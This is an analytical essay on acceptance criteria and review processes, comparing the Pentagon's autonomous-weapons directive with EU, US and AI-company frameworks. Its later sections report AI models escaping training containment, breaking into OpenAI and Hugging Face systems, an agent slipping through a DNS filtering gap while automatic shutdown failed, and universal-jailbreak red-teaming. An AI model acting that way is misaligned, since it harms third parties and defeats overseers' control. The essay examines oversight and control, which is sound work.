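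Suppose the army's tank-hunting munition attacks the wrong object in 2 out of 1,000 trials. Three officials could respond differently and all be applying the directive correctly. One might approve because tired soldiers do worse, another might refuse because the two wrong objects were farm vehicles with people in them, and the third might want 5,000 more trials.

The list for the second round is looser still. Before a weapon is fielded, the officials must verify that the tests "assess" its reliability under realistic conditions. Read literally, this means they have to check that someone measured the reliability, not that it reached any particular level. They would presumably reject a weapon that did badly, but they would have to set the threshold themselves.

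The directive comes closest to setting a pass mark in its list of duties for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons. These include new testing methods and "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive therefore leaves the thresholds for researchers to work out, and it sets no deadline. It also doesn't require anyone to publish them, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has set any.

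The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, the official and the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write testable requirements for following the department's AI principles. Testers must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", but the directive doesn't specify how demanding those requirements must be. So the munition's fuze and radio need concrete, testable requirements, but no equivalent rule covers how accurately its software must recognize a tank. This difference is understandable because engineers have specified fuzes for a century, but the munition is subject to senior review because of its software.

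### What a testable criterion contains

A real acceptance criterion for the munition would have to state what counts as an error, how many errors are too many, how sure the testers must be, and under what conditions they test. For example, it could require 95% confidence that, in scenes drawn at random from an agreed collection, the munition attacks something other than an enemy tank less than once in 10,000 attacks.

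After n trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This criterion therefore takes about 30,000 error-free trials, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. A reusable test drone that made 20 mock attacks a day would need just over four years to complete 30,000.

Requiring a perfect record is also hard on good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 1 in 50,000 is five times better than the criterion demands, yet it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. The testers could allow a few errors, but then they would need more trials to be equally sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000:

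| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the munition with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 93% |

A limit on wrong attacks isn't enough by itself, because a munition that never attacked anything would meet it. The directive also requires the weapon to meet the aims of its mission, so the criterion needs a second number, such as attacking at least 80% of the real tanks in the test scenes. Tightening one requirement usually makes the other harder to meet, because more cautious software also misses more tanks.

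Officials have to choose these numbers themselves, because statistics cannot determine what error rate is acceptable. They might accept 1 in 1,000 for open desert, which would take 3,000 trials without an error to show, or about five months with the same drone. They might want a much lower rate for a town. In either case, they would have to choose explicitly, and a later official could see what they had chosen.

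### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule works only if the trials are independent. Suppose the testers build 300 scenes and fly each one 100 times. If the software always makes the same decision in the same scene, they have 300 independent results instead of 30,000, and the error rate could still be 1 in 100.

The rule is also reliable only if the war resembles the tests. Suppose the munition errs once in 100,000 attacks in open country and once in 500 in towns, and that only 1% of the test scenes are in towns. Its overall error rate in the tests is about 1 in 33,000, well within the criterion. If half of the attacks in the war are in towns, the same munition's error rate rises to about 1 in 1,000.

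Testers could fix that problem by testing towns separately, but they can't do this for every difference that might matter because they don't know all of them. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes that respond to countless stimuli in their surroundings. The directive's definition of a failure also includes failures caused by "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which nobody can put into a test collection.

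An enemy makes the problem worse because it doesn't choose situations at random. Suppose the munition mistakes a truck with a certain pattern of hot metal plates for a tank once in 10,000 ordinary scenes. An enemy that discovers this error can park such trucks wherever it wants the munitions to go, and most of the munitions may fail in the same way on the same day.

The Pentagon recognizes this, since it requires testing against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. A criterion for that kind of test would have to set a limit on the attacker's effort instead of the error rate. For instance, five engineers with $100,000 and a captured munition might get a month to find a trick that works more than half the time, and the munition would pass if they failed. The test would give a definite pass or fail, though the result would depend a lot on which engineers the Pentagon hired.

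Software updates also make testing harder because, strictly speaking, 30,000 clean trials are evidence only about the software version tested. A program that updated its software every month and repeated the full test each time would need 1,000 trials a day. The directive more practically requires programs to test each change for its effect on critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible.

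So even a well-written criterion applies only to one version of a weapon in one set of conditions. That is a reason to write the conditions into the approval and have it lapse when they change, but a weak reason to have no criterion.

### The case for an open standard

There is still a reasonable case for the Pentagon's wording, because the requirements have to suit missiles, gun turrets and swarms of small drones. Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version "lays out requirements" for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If an interceptor over an empty ocean picks the wrong object, it usually wastes a missile. The same mistake by the tank-hunting munition might kill a family. A single permitted error rate would therefore be needlessly strict for the interceptor or far too lax for the munition.

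The right amount of human judgment varies too. The sailor watching a ship's gun has a few seconds to stop it, while the officer sending munitions into a valley may have an hour to think. A rule that gave every operator at least 30 seconds to consider each target would make the gun useless and hardly affect the officer.

An open-ended standard also makes it harder for officials to avoid responsibility. If the rule were "fewer than 1 error in 10,000", they could approve a weapon they distrusted on the grounds that it had passed, then blame the rule if the weapon failed. Programs would also design their weapons to fall just within the limit.

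Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense liked the 2023 version of the directive because it clarified the approval process without imposing major new limits. The text had grown from 15 pages to 24, partly to add a flow chart and set up the working group. A clear process helps program managers who don't know whom to contact, but it doesn't specify how reliable a weapon has to be.

The weak point in this defense is that open standards usually depend on a record of past decisions. Courts have no numerical threshold for whether a driver took "reasonable care" either. But they publish their reasons, the losing side can usually appeal, and the vagueness is tolerable because thousands of earlier cases show what reasonable care means in fog or near a school. The Pentagon's standard is just as vague, but its reviewers do not publish their decisions, the directive provides no appeal, and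 as of 2019 the reviewers had not made any decisions.

Without a stated standard, the reviewers' decisions are hard to compare. Suppose one set of officials approves a munition with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and their successors refuse one with a rate of 1 in 5,000. The second group might have a good reason, such as a bigger warhead, or they might be more nervous, and it would be hard to find out which.

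Without technical acceptance criteria, a refused program also has no standard it can use to contest the decision. The army could not show that its munition met the requirements, nor could a critic of an approval show that the weapon fell short.

Without technical acceptance criteria, officials also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. Suppose they wrote down that they expected no more than 1 wrong attack in 2,000, and the munition then made 3 in its first 400 attacks. A result that bad would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of happening if the expectation had been right, so the officials would know that they or the testers had made a mistake. If they had recorded only that the risk was "acceptable", they could see the same three errors and still believe their judgment had been sound.

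The Pentagon could keep the general rule open-ended and still have criteria for each weapon. The program would propose them in the first round of review, and the officials would settle them before anyone had test results. In the second round, the officials would compare the results with the criteria and give written reasons for approving any weapon that missed one. The criteria could then differ between the interceptor and the munition, and three named people would still be responsible. Programs might still design weapons just to pass the test, but testers could make that harder by keeping the test scenarios secret.

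### The Senate's draft defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would put some of this into law. Just Security counts five senators who introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text mostly follows the bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and also takes substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not oppose these weapons.

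The Senate Armed Services Committee lists standards for human judgment among the things the draft specifies. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but adds features that a weapon must have. Testers could check most of them:

| Required feature | What a tester could check | What would remain a matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Whether an operator can follow an attack as it happens | Whether the operator is really paying attention |
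| A way to intervene or end an attack | How often the stop command works, and how fast | How fast is fast enough |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Whether the operator gets control when the software crashes | Whether the operator could then use the weapon well |
| Monitoring data for the controllers | Which facts appear on the screen | Whether they are "adequate" |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Whether an investigator can reconstruct an attack | How much detail the records need |
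| Compliance with international law and the rules of engagement | Whether the weapon obeys specific limits, such as a no-strike area | Whether an attack's harm to civilians was excessive |

This is an improvement, because a weapon without a stop command would clearly fail. But according to the Arms Control Association, these features have no numerical thresholds, so a stop command that worked nine times out of ten might pass.

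The draft's testing criteria look less new, because the requirement that weapons function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" comes almost word for word from the 2023 directive. Congress would therefore be protecting the same undefined standard.

If the proposed two-thirds cut to the operational testing office's budget reduced trials proportionally, from 30,000 to 10,000, error-free trials would show only that the error rate was below 1 in 3,300. But the military services run many of the tests themselves, so the bigger loss might be the people who can tell whether a service's test was realistic.

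The draft's central record of incidents may be its most useful part, because near misses are more common than accidents and so provide evidence sooner. To calculate an error rate, however, the Pentagon would also need to know how often each weapon had been used. Three wrong attacks would be alarming out of a total of 400, but might be better than any human crew could manage out of 400,000. The Pentagon could get that total by counting the required records of target selection.

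In a letter published by ARI, an AI policy group, campaigners asked Congress for a more definite rule: "a human operator must make the decision to approve and engage a target". Testers could check whether the weapon ever fires without approval. The campaigners also asked that the operator have enough time and information for "genuine judgment", which no test can confirm. An officer who approves a target after two minutes may have thought hard about it or may have trusted the machine, and the log would look the same. The testable requirement would also ban the munition's tank-hunting mode, which makes it a different kind of rule from the directive.

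The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 in June. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's provision would effectively override the rewrite of the directive that the White House had ordered a few days earlier. Kelly still voted against the bill, partly because of its $1.15 trillion cost. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on June 15 as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

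The House Armed Services Committee would instead have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would extend the rules to some of the software that worries Horowitz, but would not by itself make their standards any clearer.

The House passed its version of the defense bill 216–212 on July 22, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote. By September 18 the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include AI safeguards. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending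 bill, still refers to the defense bill by its Senate number, which suggests the defense bill had not yet become law. No final text had been found by early December, so it is unclear whether the review provisions will survive.

### Acceptable risk under the EU's code

Unlike the Pentagon's directive, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires written acceptance criteria. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

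Signatories must define a series of measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, though they may also take account of its tendencies or risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that there is always a next danger point to watch for. Signatories can use other criteria for some risks, but they must use tiers for four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

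The developer must then explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. It may continue developing or release the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

Suppose a developer defines its biological tiers by how many of the five steps to a weapon become twice as easy for a novice. Tier 1 means no steps, tier 2 means one or two, and tier 3 means three or more. The developer decides that tier 2 is acceptable with filters and that tier 3 is not acceptable. Testers can measure which tier a model is in, but not whether tier 2 with filters is acceptable. The code sets no limit of its own but requires the developer to justify its decision.

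Two developers could therefore set different acceptance criteria and both follow the code. But they would set them before the decision, and the Commission's AI Office receives the documents that contain them. If one company released models in a tier that another considered unacceptable, the office could ask both why. A Pentagon official comparing two munitions in the same way would first have to work out what the earlier reviewers had considered acceptable.

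### What companies' safeguards have to achieve

The companies' own frameworks often define the thresholds more precisely than the standards for the safeguards they trigger. Under its framework, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model with a High capability. Google DeepMind wrote in September 2025 that its analyses before a release would show how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels". Both phrases are as vague as the Pentagon's "acceptable levels".

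Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as it stood when the company first applied it in May 2025, was more detailed. Expert testers had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It made clear what the testers should attempt, but it didn't define "highly unlikely" or "consistently". If attackers succeeded in 1 attempt out of 50, reasonable people could disagree about whether the model had passed.

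Some of the security measures that Anthropic adopted at the same time are much easier to test. One was "two-party authorization" for access to the model's weights, the stored parameters that a thief would need to copy. A tester can ask one employee to try to access the weights alone, and the attempt should fail every time. But passing that test doesn't show that the weights are safe, because two employees might cooperate or a hacker might bypass the authorization system. Companies and regulators who insist on testable criteria may end up with many such checks and still not know whether the weights are safe.

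Testers can put numbers on the larger question too. Before introducing its filters, Anthropic offered rewards for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get a prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on this over two months, and nobody succeeded. The 3/n rule works for hours as well as trials, so we can say with 95% confidence that testers of that skill would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average.

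The earlier test's 3,000 hours without a success could not rule out a rate as high as about one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who put in 10,000 hours would find about ten universal jailbreaks, and they would need only one, since they can share it. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved version, which refused fewer harmless questions, to the public for a week. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The versions were different, but one success in 3,700 hours is well within the earlier test's limit.

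A company could turn this into a criterion by requiring, for example, 30,000 hours of skilled attack without a universal jailbreak. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $3 million, much less than training a frontier model. Anthropic's standard didn't specify a number of hours, so Anthropic had to decide for itself how many were enough.

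## When AI models are reviewed, who decides, and who can set the review aside

The Pentagon reviews an autonomous weapon before full engineering work starts and again before troops use it. An AI company could review a model before training it, before its own staff use it for real work, or before customers get it. Staff use has no close counterpart in weapons development, because AI engineers often work with a new model well before the public does, while the army doesn't use unfinished munitions to help build the next ones.

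*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run to keep the burden low, but at that stage the company has no finished model to test.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

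| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff's everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for the public and other organizations | Alignment, filters and investigations after the fact |

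Alignment here means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies on keeping the model isolated.

Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. One test replays records from Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see what the new model would have done. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts the model set off while staff were using it. The Pentagon's second round relies on trials that simulate combat, whereas OpenAI has a record of its model doing real work. That record is probably better evidence, but collecting it carries some risk because the model can already reach the company's code.

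Both of these reviews take place after OpenAI has a model to review. The nearest thing to the Pentagon's first approval is a proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) to require structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. That review would come partway through training, after pretraining. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

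Suppose the safety case for a training run relies on two barriers to keep the model from reaching the internet. If each barrier has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap the model could find, and the gaps are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If both barriers depend on the same network setting, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. A reviewer would therefore need evidence that each barrier works and that the two are independent.

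### Incidents before release

OpenAI had practical reasons to look at training more closely. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. A review before release would therefore never have covered it.

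In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as the models being monitored.

On September 20 an agent working on a training task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, staff had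 to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false.

OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. It also decided to start a fresh training run with more work on alignment rather than resume training the model involved.

The September incident is weak evidence that a model in training could cause a disaster, since the agent had only asked a chatbot a question. It is much better evidence that a company can lose control of a model before any release review, even when its monitors work. The July break-in, which harmed another company, is stronger evidence of this.

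The directive exempts laboratory work and early prototypes from the senior review. That is reasonable for the army's loitering munition, because a prototype without a warhead can do little harm beyond the test range. But a model in training may already have most of the finished product's abilities and less of its safety training. OpenAI also uses models in research on a larger scale than most customers would. It once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Copying the directive's timing would therefore exempt a model from review during one of its more dangerous periods.

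### Stopping a job that has already passed

Even a good review can approve something that later goes wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and output also stops if the Control Room itself fails.

The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For another kind of alert, if detection took 15 minutes, as it did in September, and staff used the full 30 minutes allowed by the August rule, the model would run for about 46 minutes. In that time, one agent acting every five seconds would take about 550 actions, and 10,000 agents would take about 5.5 million. Cutting the 35 seconds to zero,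 which OpenAI is working on, would barely change that total.

### When a changed model counts as new

A review applies to a particular version of a system, so a rule must also specify when a later version needs another review. The Pentagon requires a new review when a weapon differs substantially from the one its officials approved.

California's SB 53 uses a similar phrase, requiring a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model. The law doesn't define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

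The European Commission's guidelines instead set a compute threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer trains the model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model.

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it after tests in which it completes a simulated break-in to a corporate network 5% of the time. The company then runs four rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the success rate rises to 15%, 30%, 45% and then 60%. The extra training adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% of the original, for a total of 5.2 × 10²⁵.

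| Rule | What it compares | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| California | Total compute with 10²⁶ FLOP | Just over half the threshold, so no report |
| EU, if the original developer does the training | Nothing, because it is the same model | No new model, but the existing duties continue |
| EU, if another company does the training | Added compute with a third of the original | 30%, so the other company does not become the provider |
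| The directive's test, applied to AI | The new version with the approved one | Almost certainly a new review |

Because the EU's limit is a fraction, it allows more compute as the original model gets larger. Here another company could use up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming the provider. Training a model from scratch with that much compute would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The EU's approach works better when the original developer does the training, because that developer has to keep its risk assessment up to date. OpenAI has to revise its safety reports if later training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI also reassesses at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. A model that gains access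 to a company's email system, for example, can do more damage without any further training, so that change would trigger neither compute rule.

The directive's test suits AI better than weapons in one respect, because an AI company can rerun an automated test after every update, while the army would have to fly its munition again. If the rule required a new review whenever the success rate rose 20 percentage points above the approved version's, the second round of training would trigger one. No single round raises the rate by more than 15 points, so a company that compared each version only with the previous one would never have to hold another review.

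### Who can refuse

The three officials who review the army's munition are outside the weapons program but inside the same department. They may want the weapon, but they don't answer to its program manager, and any one of them can block it.

OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The advisers have less power than any of the three Pentagon officials, because executives can overrule them. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and any one of them can block the system, the chance of stopping it is 87.5%. If two of them can only advise, and the third ignores their advice, the chance is 50%. The real difference is probably smaller, because people who read the same briefing tend to miss the same things.

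Company executives do sometimes refuse to release a model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". That decision presumably cost the company sales, so the review was more than a formality. It is harder to know what a company would do if holding back a model cost it much more. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. It quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that the length and strength of such efforts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

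Outside evaluators have less to gain from a release. In November OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. At least one of the four had already been willing to publish findings that could embarrass OpenAI. According to TechSpot, Transluce published evidence in September that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed the incident, and the department found no sign that the attempt had affected its website or databases.

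But OpenAI still decides whether to release the models these organizations assess. It also controls the assessors' access, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. To give outside assessors the same power as a Pentagon official, a company would have to promise not to release a model without their agreement.

A law could give governments that power, but US officials mostly don't have it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill was still in committee in early September, The Next Web (2026) reported. It would let the government stop a model after an incident, whereas Pentagon officials can refuse a weapon before one happens. The government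 also has trouble getting information. OpenAI declined to give Congress the logs of its July incident, a refusal that Representative Greg Casar called deeply concerning.

### The June 2026 order

The federal government offers to examine frontier models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, three days before the memorandum that ordered an update of the directive. The order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

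Developers can then choose to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure

The trigger resembles the directive's because it depends on what a model can do, but the two processes have little else in common. The order sets no standard for approval and gives nobody the power to refuse it. It expressly rules out reading this part as authority for a mandatory license or clearance before release. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model that skipped the process should have gone through it.

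Thirty days is a short time for a difficult assessment. METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, although METR had fewer staff than the government could assign and was studying a broader question. The order also ties access to a planned release, so it doesn't provide similar access to a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Before the order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the center's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks. The order mentions only cyber capabilities as the basis for its threshold.

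The White House finalized the new framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, though the order describes it as voluntary. Both could be accurate, because a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to decline. Without the text, outsiders can't tell how much pressure companies are under or what they have agreed to.

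At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord would strengthen the companies' internal reviews but leave the companies in charge of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" rather than on evidence that others can verify.

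### Setting the review aside

A waiver lets one weapon skip the Pentagon's senior review, but the next weapon still has to go through it.

A company can instead change its policy, which affects every later model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards for a new level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of such policies, so the commitment Anthropic dropped was fairly standard.

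The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would be less able to do useful safety research. It also thought that a company acting alone could not achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic's old policy required for the most capable models.

The argument about competition is strong for some dangers and weak for others. If the danger is that somebody will build a model that can design new biological weapons, the leading company can delay that by no more than its lead over its rivals, however long it pauses. But if the danger is that the company's own model will escape during training, a pause prevents that while it lasts, whatever competitors do. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were of this second kind. They lasted about two weeks each, so they are weak evidence that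 a company could sustain a year-long pause.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including safety researchers and people who want AI development to go faster. They probably had different reasons for signing, and the number of signatures is weak evidence that the charge is right.

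The criticism is most convincing on timing. Anthropic dropped the commitment nine months before announcing that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research, the point at which a promise to pause would have mattered most. In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly and in advance, whereas keeping the promise in writing and then breaking it under pressure would have misled everyone who relied on it.

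OpenAI's framework also allows for exceptions. The April 2025 update says that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This is closer to the Pentagon's waiver because it has stated conditions and requires an announcement, but OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met. According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 with the stated aim of extending safeguards across training, which would make the rules stricter.

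Anthropic can still pause without a commitment, as it did on November 30 when it stopped general releases of new advanced models, and it can end that pause whenever it likes. Companies that want to keep this freedom could copy the notice that Congress requires for waivers. Within 30 days of releasing a model that an earlier version of their policy would have stopped, they could publish the model's name, their reasons and a date for reconsidering the decision.
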